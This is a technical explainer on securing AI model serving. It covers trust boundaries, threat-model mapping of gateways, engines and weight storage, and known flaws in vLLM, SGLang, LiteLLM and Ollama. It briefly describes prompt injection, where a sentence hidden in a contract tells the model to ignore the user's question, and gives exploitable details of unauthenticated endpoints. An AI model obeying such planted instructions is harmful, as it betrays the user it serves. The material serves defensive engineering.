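# Trust boundaries, segmentation and audit points in AI model serving

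## How a model is served and what a trust boundary does

Serving an AI model means running it so that people and programs can send it requests and get answers. Few organisations own the hardware that a large language model needs, so most rent access to a model that a provider runs, which they reach over the internet through an application programming interface (API). One installation usually serves many customers at once, and neither the provider nor the other customers have any particular reason to trust a given customer.

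Security engineers handle arrangements like this by dividing the system into parts, then checking and recording what passes between them. Most of the underlying ideas date from the early 1970s, when the shared machine was a mainframe and the untrusted party was a programmer at a terminal. They apply fairly well to model serving, but with some serious gaps.

### The path of a request

Suppose a law firm's program sends a contract and a question about it. The request travels over an encrypted connection to the gateway, the component that receives outside requests. It includes an API key, a secret string that identifies the firm as one of the provider's tenants (customers whose data must be kept separate). The gateway looks up the key, applies the tenant's rate limit, may filter the content, and starts counting tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes and that the provider bills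 for. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Models to Services*, a review of 120 studies of model-service security, that this interface is also the customer's only means of seeing which model answered and what it cost.

The gateway forwards the request to a serving engine, the software that schedules requests and runs the model on accelerators, which are chips such as GPUs that do the arithmetic. The engine turns the text into tokens and queues the request. At every step, its scheduler picks a batch of requests to process together, because processing them one at a time would waste most of the accelerator's capacity. The engine may therefore process the contract in the same batch as a stranger's request.

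The model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, are stored as files. When a replica (one running copy of the model) starts, the engine loads them into the fast memory packaged with the accelerators, usually splitting them over several chips. The model then handles each request in two phases. It first processes the whole prompt and, for every token, stores intermediate results called keys and values in the KV cache. It then writes its answer one token at a time, and the accelerators read through the weights and the KV cache again for each new token. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST, note that this makes serving even more memory-intensive than training. It also puts the weights, the provider's most valuable file, in the same chips as the customers' data.

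The engine turns each token into text and passes it to the gateway, which streams it to the law firm while the model generates the rest. Afterwards, the engine may keep the KV cache so that a later request with the same opening does not have to repeat the computation. vLLM, an open-source serving engine, does this by default.

By the time the last word arrives, the contract has left traces in the memory of the gateway and the engine's host machine, in the KV cache, and in any log that includes prompt text. Such a log needs as much protection as the prompts. Credentials are also spread across the system. The law firm has its API key, the gateway holds a credential that the engine accepts, the engine holds another that opens the weight storage, and administrators hold credentials that let them replace any of this software. The gateway and the engine's hosts produce logs, which normally go to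 a separate monitoring system.

### Boundaries, crossings and the points that guard them

A trust boundary is a line in a system across which one side should not rely on the other to behave correctly without a check. The obvious example is the line between the internet and the gateway. A crossing is any permitted passage of data, commands or credentials over a trust boundary, such as the contract going in, the answer coming out, or an engineer's order to restart a replica. The enforcement point is the component that allows or refuses a crossing, and an audit point is a place where a crossing leaves a record that someone can examine later.

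*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes an impenetrable wall around each thing that warrants separate protection, with a door in the wall and a guard who knows who may enter and can recognise them. The wall is the trust boundary and the guard is the enforcement point. The paper's picture has no audit point, which would be a visitors' book on the guard's desk. One component, such as the gateway, often handles both enforcement and auditing, but the two can fail separately. It may let an intruder in, or it may fail to record who entered.

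A firewall or a separate subnet limits which machines can send packets to which, but it doesn't establish whether the receiver should trust those packets, so a network diagram is not a map of trust boundaries. If an engine accepts every request that comes from the gateway's subnet, an attacker who takes over any machine on that subnet can submit requests as any tenant. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, observed that networked computers accepted each other's messages on the questionable assumption that the computer at the other end was secure, so an attacker who controlled one node could compromise the whole network.

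Some trust boundaries also have no corresponding network division. Zhou and colleagues place one between tenants inside the shared serving engine, where requests from different customers share batches and caches. They place another inside the prompt, between the developer's instructions, the user's input and text from third parties. Current models have no enforcement point at this second boundary, because all of this text reaches them as tokens in a single sequence. A sentence hidden in the contract that tells the model to ignore the law firm's question would arrive in the same sequence as the question.

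Many divisions between components are not trust boundaries. In an earlier version of vLLM, the scheduler shared a process with the first of the workers that run the model. The developers later separated them because the asymmetric arrangement complicated the design. That is good engineering, but it does not create a trust boundary by itself. A workable test is to assume that an attacker controls everything on one side of a division and ask what would stop the next message to the other side. If nothing would, the division is not a trust boundary.

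### Principles from the age of shared mainframes

The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to use one computer at the same time. The danger was that a malicious user with a legitimate account would write a program to take over the operating system. Anderson's panel proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by any program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of authorised kinds of access. The list is like a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing they might reach, and entries such as "read" or "write" in the cells.

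Anderson sets three requirements for whatever hardware and software does the checking:

- It must be tamper-proof.
- It must always be invoked. If some programs can skip the check, they become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the other two requirements themselves.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. In the companion volume, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, Anderson equates this with being capable of proof.

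He then tries them on a real system, Honeywell's GCOS III. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, which is a kind of reference monitor. But programs had to call the operating system for basic functions such as input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check switched off, so the check was not always invoked. Counting the operating system itself as the monitor would not solve the problem, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely. Testers had also broken in several times already, so the system was not tamper-proof.

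A shared serving engine is in much the same position as GCOS III. It handles every tenant's data with full privileges, on top of libraries and drivers that nobody could test exhaustively. To meet Anderson's requirements, an operator has to put the mechanism in a smaller component, such as the service that releases the weights from storage. Even then, according to Anderson, the concept assumes reliable user identification, physical security, protected communications and working hardware.

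Saltzer and Schroeder drew eight design principles from the experience of those years and thought they were most useful as warnings. Three of them matter most here. One is *complete mediation*: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." It applies during start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as normal running, and it made Saltzer and Schroeder wary of any system that remembers the result of an earlier check. For example, if the gateway checks the API key only when a request begins, a thief using the law firm's stolen key will still receive the rest of a long streamed answer after the firm cancels the key.

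Under *least privilege*, every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The gateway doesn't need to read the weights, so it should hold no credential that opens them. An attacker who captures the gateway then gains no direct access to the weights. Saltzer and Schroeder add that the principle gives a rationale for where to put firewalls and reduces the number of programs to audit when someone misuses a privilege. *Separation of privilege* requires two keys held by different parties, as with a bank's safe-deposit box, so that no single accident or deception is enough to gain access. Copying weights out of storage is a natural operation to protect this way.

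Two more of Saltzer and Schroeder's ideas fit model serving badly. Under *least common mechanism*, designers should minimise the machinery that users share, because every shared mechanism is a potential path for information between them. Providers deliberately break this rule in their serving engines because sharing makes the service affordable. Under *compromise recording*, a reliable record of a theft can sometimes stand in for preventing it. For example, a commander who knows that the enemy has his tactical plan can draw up another. A provider whose weights have leaked can hardly train a different model that quickly. Saltzer and Schroeder also doubted whether such records could be trusted, since a clever attacker can undo them, and that doubt still applies to every audit log.

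Zero trust, which NIST set out in 2020 in its Special Publication 800-207, is the modern form of complete mediation. Under zero trust, a machine gets no trust from its place on the internal network. Guo and Tomlinson say it assumes that breaches are inevitable and requires continuous authentication and authorisation of every user, device, application and workflow. The US National Security Agency sums it up as "never trust, always verify", according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*. Zero trust directly addresses Anderson's worry about networks. But Guo and Tomlinson go too far when they write that it prevents theft of the model even after an attacker has compromised one component, because that depends on the component. The machines that run the model must be able to read the weights, so an attacker who controls all the machines of one replica has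 the weights, however strict the checks are elsewhere.

Several features of model serving make these principles harder to apply. The hardware is so expensive that operators share it among unrelated customers and resist any safeguard that leaves it idle. Much of the provider's investment is in one file, the weights, and anyone who copies it can run the model. The input is free text, so the gateway can check who sent a request far more easily than it can predict what the request will make the model do. The software also changes quickly. In May 2026, vLLM's developers described a way to add and remove workers while the service is running, so a diagram of the connections between components can be out of date within hours.

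### The four zones of NIST's draft

The closest thing to a standard picture of the whole installation is Guo and Tomlinson's draft, which NIST published in July 2026 as Special Publication 800-239. They keep the four zones of NIST's earlier architecture for scientific supercomputers and work out what changes when the machine trains and serves AI models.

| Zone | What it holds in an AI data centre | What a scientific supercomputer has instead |
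|---|---|---|
| Access | The AI gateway; logins for users and administrators; transfer nodes that move data in and out | Logins, command lines, web portals and data transfer, with no stream of model requests |
| Computing | Densely packed accelerators, with weights and KV caches in their memory; fast links between them; training and serving software | Compute nodes for simulations, which need higher-precision arithmetic |
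| Data storage | Object stores for raw data, with databases and file systems alongside; connections to outside sources | Mainly fast parallel file systems for very large datasets |
| Management | Configuration, identity and scheduling, with much heavier monitoring, logging and compliance checks | The same administrative tools, with a lighter load of monitoring |

The access zone differs most between a supercomputer and an AI data centre. A supercomputer's users log in and submit jobs, while an AI data centre takes requests from a far larger and more varied public. Its gateway has to route those requests, count tokens, filter content and often log both prompts and answers. Guo and Tomlinson conclude that an AI data centre's access zone faces greater threats than a supercomputer's. They add that some high-security sites could limit the rate at which data enters and leaves.

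The law firm's request passes through the access zone into the computing zone and back, while records of it go to management. The weights come from data storage. The four zones show clearly who does what, but they are too coarse to show trust boundaries because they group machines by function. The computing zone contains the weights in use, the prompts of every tenant and, at some sites, training runs, so the boundary between tenants falls entirely inside it. The gateway is not always in its own zone either, since Guo and Tomlinson allow for one in the computing zone, for instance to serve AI agents. An operator who built only the four zones would control entry at one point but would not separate the tenants behind it.

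The draft is also an early one, which Guo and Tomlinson present as groundwork for guidelines that NIST has yet to write. They write that AI data centre security currently suffers from "a lack of established standards, guidelines, and best practices". The draft leaves out buildings, power and cooling, supply chains and staff. Comments closed on September 25, 2026. NIST's page for the draft lists only the July version, and no later one seems to have appeared by early December.

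Operators use general security standards. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* surveys where the assumptions behind the most common ones, such as ISO/IEC 27001 and NIST's own SP 800-53, don't hold for AI. Private companies don't have to follow the new draft for now. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), warns clients not to rely on that, because SP 800-53 became a requirement in federal contracts and the draft could too.

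## Mapping the components, parties and crossings of a serving system

An operator can only guard the crossings it knows about, so the work starts with a map. In its finished form, the map is a table with one row for each crossing. Engineers can build it in five steps:

1. List the assets, meaning anything that would cause a loss if somebody copied, changed or blocked it.
2. List the parties, and write down what each one must not learn and must not change.
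3. Draw the data flows between the components.
4. Mark which of those flows are crossings.
5. Name the enforcement point and the audit point of each crossing. A crossing that lacks either is a finding, which somebody has to fix or knowingly accept.

### The steps applied to an example

In this invented example, a provider serves a model with one trillion parameters at one byte each, so the weights take up 1 TB. The size is realistic, since Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) puts the largest models at hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters. The provider runs 20 replicas in a data centre that another company operates, so accelerator memory holds 20 TB of weights at once. The service has 400 tenants, including the law firm. Together they send 100 requests a second, or 8.64 million a day, and the service generates 50,000 output tokens a second, an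 average of 500 per answer.

The weights and the tenants' data are obvious assets. Zhou and colleagues add four classes that are easier to forget: application material such as system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to the model), training and retrieval data, the model's behaviour, and service resources such as computing time and billing. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European standards body ETSI, requires an inventory of assets and the dependencies between them. The KV cache shows why dependencies matter. The engine computes it from prompts, so it needs the same protection as they do, even though it looks like a technical by-product.

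In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer and Young (2026) planned an AI data centre intended to withstand attacks by a nation-state. They started from the losses they had to prevent, listed the steps of the process, and cut every unnecessary step and feature. The resulting design had fixed software, no networking and very few people on site. A public API needs a network, but removing unnecessary steps and features is still worth copying because it leaves fewer crossings to guard.

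Leviathan Security's *The Calculus of Threat Modeling* offers a useful definition for listing the parties. A *principal* is any active part of a system whose access differs from that of something it talks to, so both people and programs count. In the example, the law firm must not learn other tenants' prompts or change its own token count. The data-centre company must not learn the weights or any prompt, or alter the software. An on-call engineer may restart a replica but must not copy its memory. The provider's own engineers can easily leave the provider off the list when they draw the map, but it belongs there because the law firm doesn't want it to retain a copy of the contract or secretly substitute a cheaper model.

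Most data flow diagrams use the elements that Shostack (2008) describes in *Experiences Threat Modeling At Microsoft*: processes, data stores, data flows and external entities, with a dotted line for each trust boundary. The gateway is a process, the weight storage is a data store and the law firm is an external entity. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* warns against drawing the simplified system in the design documents instead of the one that actually runs. To find what the documents omit, Leviathan Security's interviewers ask the team for every connection to each box, talk about baseball for a while, and then ask again.

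To mark the crossings, the engineers first merge any boxes that run with the same privileges, since nothing protects those boxes from one another. For each boundary that remains, they record its location, the policy that should apply there, and the technical system that enforces it. Shostack + Friends' *Boundaries, Not Trust Boundaries (Threat Model Thursday)* uses the word "boundary" to cover all three. Between the gateway and the serving engine, the location is a network connection. The policy might be that the engine accepts requests only from the gateway, each with a tenant's identity attached, and the enforcing system is the engine's check of the gateway's credential.

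A real map can have dozens of crossings, so the team needs to decide which to examine first. Leviathan Security estimates the severity of a threat as roughly the difference in privilege between the two sides, multiplied by the complexity of the interface. A tenant reaching the engine through the gateway scores high on both, because the tenant starts with one API key, the engine holds the weights and everyone's prompts, and the interface accepts arbitrary text. The analyst then assumes that the attacker has captured the engine and repeats the estimate from there.

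ETSI also requires the threats to be reviewed again whenever someone adds or updates a setting or configuration option. For a service that changes weekly, this means keeping the map with the configuration files and reviewing them together.

### A checklist from 120 studies

A team that maps its system from scratch will miss things, but it can check its map against Zhou and colleagues' review. The review divides a service into five layers: model supply, the serving engine, the interface, prompt assembly, and what happens to the output. It also defines five trust boundaries and six classes of adversary.

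| Trust boundary | Adversaries who cross it |
|---|---|
| Client and interface | Users who only send queries; users who upload harmful fine-tuning data; observers who infer answers from the size of encrypted packets |
| Tenant and tenant | Observers who time responses to guess what other tenants sent |
| Developer's instructions, user's input and third-party text inside the prompt | Users who override the developer; outsiders who plant instructions in web pages or files |
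| Customer and provider | A provider or intermediary that reads data, swaps models or misreports usage |
| Provider and suppliers | Attackers who control training data, model files or software libraries |

Zhou and colleagues searched four databases for studies up to June 2026, which returned 2,316 records. After removing duplicates and screening the rest, they kept 91 and found another 29 by following citations and running targeted searches. The 120 studies consist of 52 attacks, 18 measurements or benchmarks and 50 defences. One researcher classified them all, and a second independently classified 30 of them. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, ranged from 0.71 to 0.94 depending on the question.

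Of the 120 studies, 44.2% concern behavioural integrity (whether the model follows its policies and instructions). Service integrity (whether customers get the model and the token count they pay for), availability and cost, and accountability together make up only 13.3%. None of the 50 defences deals with availability and cost or with attackers in the supply chain, and only one deals with observers who time a shared engine. The provider is the adversary in 20 defences, but a customer can deploy only 6 of these alone, and none of those 6 uses cryptography or special hardware.

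Zhou and colleagues caution that these percentages describe only their collection, which includes little recent work. They also took only a representative sample of the huge literature on behavioural integrity but searched specifically for work on service integrity and cost, so the real imbalance is probably worse. However, operators have more defences than the zeros suggest, because the review leaves out general cloud security. Ordinary measures such as rate limits and signed software help with both costs and supplier risks.

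The most important gap for someone filling in a map may be that only 7 of the 120 studies span more than one layer. None tests how defences at different layers work together. Even someone who fills in every cell is therefore assuming that the separate controls don't undermine each other.

### Three parties with reasons to distrust each other

Zhou and colleagues draw one boundary between customer and provider, but "the provider" may be two companies. In the example service, one company owns the model and another operates the machines. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes the resulting conflict pair by pair:

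- The model owner fears that the infrastructure operator's administrators will copy the weights.
- The infrastructure operator fears that software from the model owner or a tenant will attack the host machine.
- The data owner fears that the operator will read its data during processing, and that the model owner will misuse or leak it.

Ordinary encryption protects data in storage and on the network, but not during computation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain that the computation needs full access to the inputs, outputs and weights, and that methods for computing on encrypted values are not yet fast enough at this scale. All three therefore have to be in readable form on a machine that somebody operates.

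The obvious way to protect one party increases the risk to the others. An operator worried about malicious code would like to inspect what runs on its hosts, but that access would also let it read the weights and the law firm's contract. Attestation, a signed hardware statement of which code is running, partly solves this problem. Legal agreements also help, but they only deter a thief who expects to be caught.

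The conflict shrinks when one company plays two roles. A provider with its own data centre doesn't have to guard against an outside operator, but it still has to guard against its own administrators. The law firm's position hardly changes, because it has to trust the provider either way.

### How the deployment changes the map

With a public API, the provider controls the model, the engine and the gateway, and the customer sees only the interface. On cloud platforms that host other companies' models, one company supplies the model and another runs it. According to AWS's *Data protection*, Amazon's Bedrock service copies each model provider's software into accounts that Amazon's staff run. The model provider has no access to those accounts, so it can't see the logs or the customer's prompts and answers, but it has to trust Amazon with its weights.

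The choice of model can add a crossing even when nothing else changes, because some model providers require human review of prompts and answers as a condition of access. According to AWS's *Data retention*, customers who want Claude Fable 5, 5.1 or 5.2 on Bedrock normally have to let Amazon keep their prompts and answers for up to 30 days, and Amazon's reviewers may read them. Claude Opus 4.8 has no such requirement. Amazon blocks requests to the Fable models until the customer opts in, which makes the opt-in setting an enforcement point. A law firm that opts in should add this new flow of client documents to its map.

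A private deployment runs the weights for one customer, in an environment the customer controls or audits. Zhou and colleagues note that such deployments are common in finance, healthcare and government. This removes the boundary between tenants, though a bank may still want to keep its own departments apart.

A reseller adds a party in the middle. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, tested 20 relays, services that take a customer's request and forward it to a model provider. Each connection may be encrypted, but the relay decrypts the request before passing it on, so it can read or change anything. The tests compared the relays with the official versions of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5:

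- Answers to factual questions differed measurably at 7 of the 10 relays that undercut the official price, and at 2 of the 10 that charged the same or more.
- Four relays returned tool calls (requests to run some outside function) although the customer's request had switched tools off. None did so in a second round of tests.
- Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for identical requests. At one of them, the account balance showed that the customer paid for the extra tokens.

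These results don't prove fraud, because altered instructions or cached answers can also change how a model responds, the relays were not a random sample, and the gap between the price groups could be chance (p = 0.07). However, *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) found outright substitution to be widespread among the unofficial resellers it audited. One endpoint sold as GPT-5 produced output that matched the fingerprint of GLM-4-9B, a far smaller model. On the map, a relay replaces one crossing with two, and the customer can see only the first. The provider's log records the relay as the caller, so the log is a poor audit point for the customer behind the relay. Wu and colleagues' results support enforcing tool permissions in the customer's own application, since that is the one component the relay doesn't control.

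When the customer owns the hardware, the model owner has reason to distrust the customer, because its most valuable file, the model weights, sits in somebody else's building. NVIDIA's *Primary Roles* adds a fourth party to the usual three: the supplier of the software that checks the machine before releasing the key to the weights. A table in NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists what each party controls, what the others trust it to do, and what it must not have. For example, the platform operator must keep the service available but must not have the model keys or see decrypted memory. The model provider defines the approved software but gets no access to the customer's infrastructure or logs. The same table format suits step 2 in any deployment. NVIDIA also lists threats the design does not protect against, including malicious software from the model provider, an application that logs its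 own prompts, and physical attack.

Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* adds that the map should show who decides to release each sensitive asset, because the customer now makes decisions a cloud provider used to make. A machine with no outside connection needs particular care because nobody can revoke its permissions remotely.

Running a model locally doesn't remove the boundaries inside the software. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) separates four questions: whether a model file is safe to load, whether copies of a prompt remain recoverable in memory, whether the software writes prompts to disk, and whether clients of the same server can see each other's data. Software that is safe in one of these respects may be unsafe in another.

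### The map of the example service

The example service is a public API on rented infrastructure. A first mapping session might produce this table, in which every "None" is a finding.

| Crossing | Content | Distrusted party | Enforcement point | Audit point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant to gateway | Prompts, API keys | Tenants; anyone with a stolen key | Gateway's key check and rate limit | Gateway log |
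| Gateway to tenant | Answers, token counts | The provider, from the tenant's side | None | None that the tenant controls |
| Gateway to serving engine | Prompts, tenant's identity | Other machines in the cluster | Engine's check of the gateway's credential | Engine log |
| Tenant to tenant, inside the engine | Effects of shared batches and caches, such as response times | Other tenants | None | None |
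| Weight storage to replica | 1 TB of weights | Any machine that isn't an approved replica | Weight-release service | Weight-release log |
| Host to host, inside the cluster | Partial results, KV cache | Other machines on the network | Isolated network | None |
| Administrators to all hosts | Commands, settings, credentials | Administrators' devices; any single administrator | Management gateway, with a second person's approval | Session recording |
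| Build system to all hosts | Serving software, drivers | Software suppliers | Signature check on each host | Deployment log |
| All components to monitoring | Logs, metrics, memory dumps | Monitoring staff and vendors | Filter that removes prompt text | None |
| Weight storage to backup | Another 1 TB copy of the weights | Backup operator | Encryption, with the key held elsewhere | None for restores |
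| Data-centre company to all hosts | Firmware, physical access | Data-centre company | None | None that the provider controls |

Six of the eleven crossings are findings, and some are much harder to fix than others. The provider could start logging restores from backup within a day. Separating tenants inside the engine reduces throughput, and the provider can't keep the data-centre company out with software alone. The second row is there because the law firm distrusts the provider. The firm can keep its own count of requests, but it can't tell from individual answers which model wrote them. A twelfth row, for the unguarded boundary inside the prompt, would be a seventh finding.

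### Paths that maps leave out

Only the first four rows describe the path of a customer's request. A diagram that shows only those rows omits the most powerful access in the system, yet it looks complete because it explains how the service works.

Administrative access is the worst thing to omit from the map. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that a cloud provider's staff who can't log in to a machine may still be able to use a control plane to shut it down, duplicate it or change its security policy. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) describes two related mistakes in its 2019 guide *Security architecture anti-patterns*. In a *management bypass*, designers build layers of defence for user traffic but connect the management interfaces of every layer to a single switch, so an attacker who reaches the switch can skip all the layers. In *browse-up* administration, someone manages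 a sensitive system from a less trusted device, such as the laptop they use for email. Sending the session through an intermediate server produces a useful record, but malware on the laptop can still take over the session.

NCSC also suggests looking for "umbilical cords", lines that run out of the diagram to a supplier. An accelerator vendor's remote support connection is a likely example. The vendor needs to reach only the machine it supports, and the network should enforce that limit instead of relying on the vendor's procedures.

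Monitoring paths can carry confidential data that people don't expect to find there. AWS warns customers not to put confidential information in tags or name fields, because the contents may end up in billing or diagnostic logs. If the law firm labels its requests with a client's name, the name can reach systems that never handle the contract. Memory dumps are a greater risk because an engineer who saves the memory of a crashed engine process for debugging may also save prompts, and a dump of accelerator memory can include weights.

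The update path deserves a high severity score because whoever controls it can replace the software on all 20 replicas. Backups are easier to misjudge. A backup can go without a separate rating only if the main server is the only way to reach it. Leviathan Security gives the example of a blogging service whose main server fully controls both the database and its backup, so an attacker who has captured the server gains nothing more by attacking the backup. A backup of model weights, however, often has its own storage, staff and credentials, so a thief can copy it without touching a replica. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that insecure backups can defeat the confidentiality of the weights.

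A map can also be wrong about a path that it includes. vLLM's *Security* page warns that traffic between the machines of a deployment, including KV cache transfers, is insecure by default and belongs on an isolated network. According to *PYSEC-2026-567*, an entry in OSV's public database of software vulnerabilities, PyTorch, which vLLM is built on, listened on every network interface even if operators had set a private address for those transfers. An attacker who could reach the port could run code on the server. Operators can find such errors by listing the ports on which each host is actually listening and comparing them with the diagram.

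The last common error is to draw boundaries around the teams on an organisation chart. "Privilege boundaries" is a clearer term than "trust boundaries". Shostack + Friends' *Why do we call them trust boundaries?* quotes it from a 2004 book by Swiderski and Snyder, who used a dashed line to separate processes with different levels of trust. Suppose that the example provider's gateway and engine teams both deploy their software with one shared service account. An attacker who steals the account's credential from either team controls both components, so the map should show a single box. If one team runs both the gateway and the weight-release service under separate accounts, and neither account can change the other's software, the map needs two boxes with a boundary between them.

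## Controlling access at the gateway and inside the serving cluster

In the example service, every tenant's request should pass through the gateway, which can check it. A caller who reaches a serving engine by another route avoids those checks. Researchers found many such routes in 2025 and 2026, so an operator also has to control access behind the gateway.

### The gateway's checks in order

The order of the checks matters because each relies on the one before it, and because a caller the gateway hasn't identified should reach as little code as possible.

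The gateway looks up the API key in the request's headers to find the tenant that owns it before decoding the body. The body may contain an image or a compressed file, and software that unpacks such files often has bugs. Decoding the body first would expose those bugs to anyone on the internet instead of only to 400 known customers.

Next, the gateway checks whether this tenant may use this model and this function. The safest rule is to forward a short list of exact paths and refuse everything else, because serving engines answer on more paths than operators may expect. For example, vLLM's optional API key protects only paths that begin with `/v1`, `/v2`, `/inference` or `/cohere`. The server also answers on `/invocations`, which runs the same inference functions without a key. Some protected paths aren't meant for tenants either. If an operator lets vLLM load LoRA adapters (small sets of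 extra weights that change a model's behaviour) while it is running, and the gateway forwards every `/v1` path, any tenant can load one.

Limits on size and rate come third. Counting requests per minute isn't enough, because one request can require thousands of times as much computation as another. vLLM's `n` parameter sets how many separate answers to generate, and its default maximum is 16,384. At the example's average of 500 tokens per answer, a single request could generate 8.2 million tokens, which would take the whole service 164 seconds. vLLM's developers suggest a maximum such as 64 for public services, which would reduce the worst case to 32,000 tokens, or about two-thirds of a second. Limiting the size of requests in bytes isn't enough either, because a few hundred bytes of compactly encoded numerical input can expand to hundreds of gigabytes in memory. The check has to use the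 expanded size.

The gateway then removes anything that only the provider should set. If it identifies the caller to the engine by adding a header with the tenant's number, a dishonest tenant could send the same header with the law firm's number, and the engine might read that one. Deleting every incoming header that isn't on a short list of allowed headers prevents this. Some fields in the body need similar treatment. vLLM lets callers choose identifiers for images in its cache, and if two callers choose the same identifier for different images, vLLM uses whichever arrived first for both. The gateway can avoid such collisions by adding the tenant's identity to each identifier.

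Finally, the gateway attaches a tenant identity that later components can verify. A plain header is enough only if nobody else can reach the engine. A signed statement is safer, and it might contain:

- the tenant, the model and the permitted function
- a hash of the request body, so that nobody can attach the statement to a different request
- an expiry time about a minute away, to limit replays

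The gateway signs statements with a private key, and the engines hold only the matching public key, so they can verify signed statements but can't create them. If the gateway and all 20 replicas shared one secret instead, an attacker who compromised any replica could forge requests from any tenant. If an engine can't verify signatures itself, a small proxy on the same host can do it.

### The gateway as a target

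An attacker who takes over the gateway can sign statements for all 400 tenants. Two flaws in LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that companies use to reach several model providers, show how this might happen. According to ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft*, a missing authorisation check let any user, even one with read-only access, change the gateway's configuration and run code on it. The second flaw let any user redirect the gateway's outgoing requests to an attacker's server and steal the model providers' keys. LiteLLM fixed both in version 1.83.9. Infosecurity Magazine's *Warning Over High-Risk Security Vulnerabilities* reports that Check Point, the security company that found the flaws, also advises operators to test whether limited roles actually restrict users.

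An administrative interface that tenants can't reach would have kept them away from the first flaw. Apache APISIX's *Security Threat Model* (2026) describes a gateway with this separation, where customers' traffic takes one path and configuration changes go through a separate Admin API. Roles within an administrative interface offer much less protection. Apache ShenYu's *Security Model*, which covers another gateway, states that its roles prevent accidents but won't stop a malicious administrator, and recommends separate installations for operators who need strict isolation from each other. To contain the second flaw, the operator could have let the gateway connect only to the addresses of known model providers.

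### Why a tenant label does not isolate computation

The signed statement establishes whose request has arrived, but it has no effect once the engine batches that request with others. vLLM's developers say the engine provides no isolation between tenants who share a server process. That process can read all of their prompts, so anyone who takes it over can read them too.

On November 8, 2026, an attacker used a flaw in SGLang, an open-source serving engine, to run code on an inference server at NEAR AI, a company that sells access to models. According to The Block's *NEAR AI says SGLang vulnerability exposed user account details in security breach* (2026), the attacker could have observed requests in progress on that server, including those in a confidential mode that uses special hardware to hide data from the machine's operator. Correct tenant labels would not have prevented this, because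 the attacker was running code on the server that processed the requests.

A flaw in Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, could let attackers read the server's memory without running code on it, exposing API keys, system prompts and other users' conversations. The Hacker News' *Ollama Out-of-Bounds Read Vulnerability Allows Remote Process Memory Leak* (2026) reports that the flaw probably affected more than 300,000 servers. Ollama's interface has no built-in authentication, so a gateway requiring it would have kept strangers out. The gateway would not have protected users from an authorised user who could still reach the function for creating models.

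vLLM's developers recommend a separate instance for each tenant that needs isolation. In the example, this would mean 400 replicas instead of 20, each with its own 1 TB copy of the weights.

### Identities and interfaces behind the gateway

Programs behind the gateway also need to identify themselves to each other. A network address identifies only a machine, so each program needs its own *workload identity*. When a replica starts, an identity service checks with the host's management software which program is requesting the identity, then issues a certificate that names it as a serving engine. The certificate might last an hour, and the program fetches a new one before it expires.

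With *mutual authentication*, both ends of a connection present certificates. The engine confirms that the connection comes from the gateway, and the gateway confirms that it has reached a real engine. This establishes identity but not permission, so each service also needs a short list of which callers may do what. In the example, the gateway may submit requests to an engine, the deployment system may restart one, and a replica may request weights from the weight-release service. Replicas have no reason to send each other administrative commands, so an engine should refuse any that come from another replica.

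Short lifetimes help because credentials tend to end up in unintended places. The NEAR AI breach exposed two customers' API keys that were in logs. A credential that lasts an hour would probably have expired before an attacker found it. Some software also copies credentials deliberately. When vLLM runs across several machines using a framework called Ray, it can copy every environment variable from the coordinating process to the workers, apart from a few exceptions and any that the operator excludes. A storage password intended for one machine may then be on all of them. vLLM's developers recommend keeping secrets out of environment variables, for example in a secrets manager. Anyone who can connect to a Ray cluster can run code on any of its machines, so the developers also treat the whole cluster as one trust domain, and the map should show it as a single box.

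The disadvantage of short-lived certificates is that every component depends on the identity service. If that service is down for more than an hour, connections between components start to fail. The service is also part of the trusted computing base, because an attacker who controls it can impersonate any component.

Administrative commands need an interface separate from the one customers use. In vLLM, the HTTP server that answers customers also accepts commands to pause generation, cancel requests and update the weights, and these don't require the API key. An optional second interface has no authentication or encryption, and a caller can use it to shut down the engine. A proxy in front of each engine can let the gateway reach only the inference paths and the deployment system reach only the administrative ones. Other engines need similar protection. OpenVINO's *Security Considerations*,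 for example, recommends a reverse proxy to provide encryption and user authorisation for its model server.

### Flaws in serving engines

Internal ports need protection even though only the provider's own software is supposed to use them. The flaws that researchers have found in serving engines are good evidence that these ports are trust boundary crossings too.

In 2024, researchers at Oligo Security noticed that Meta's Llama Stack read messages from the network with pickle, Python's format for saving objects. A pickle file contains data and instructions for rebuilding an object, and the receiving program executes those instructions, according to CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws. Anyone who could send a message to the server's port could therefore run code on the server.

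Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* reports nearly identical code in vLLM, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, SGLang and Modular's Max Server. Developers had copied it from project to project, and the vulnerable file in SGLang began with a comment that it was adapted from vLLM. Oligo also found thousands of sockets of the same type communicating unencrypted over the public internet, some clearly belonging to working inference servers.

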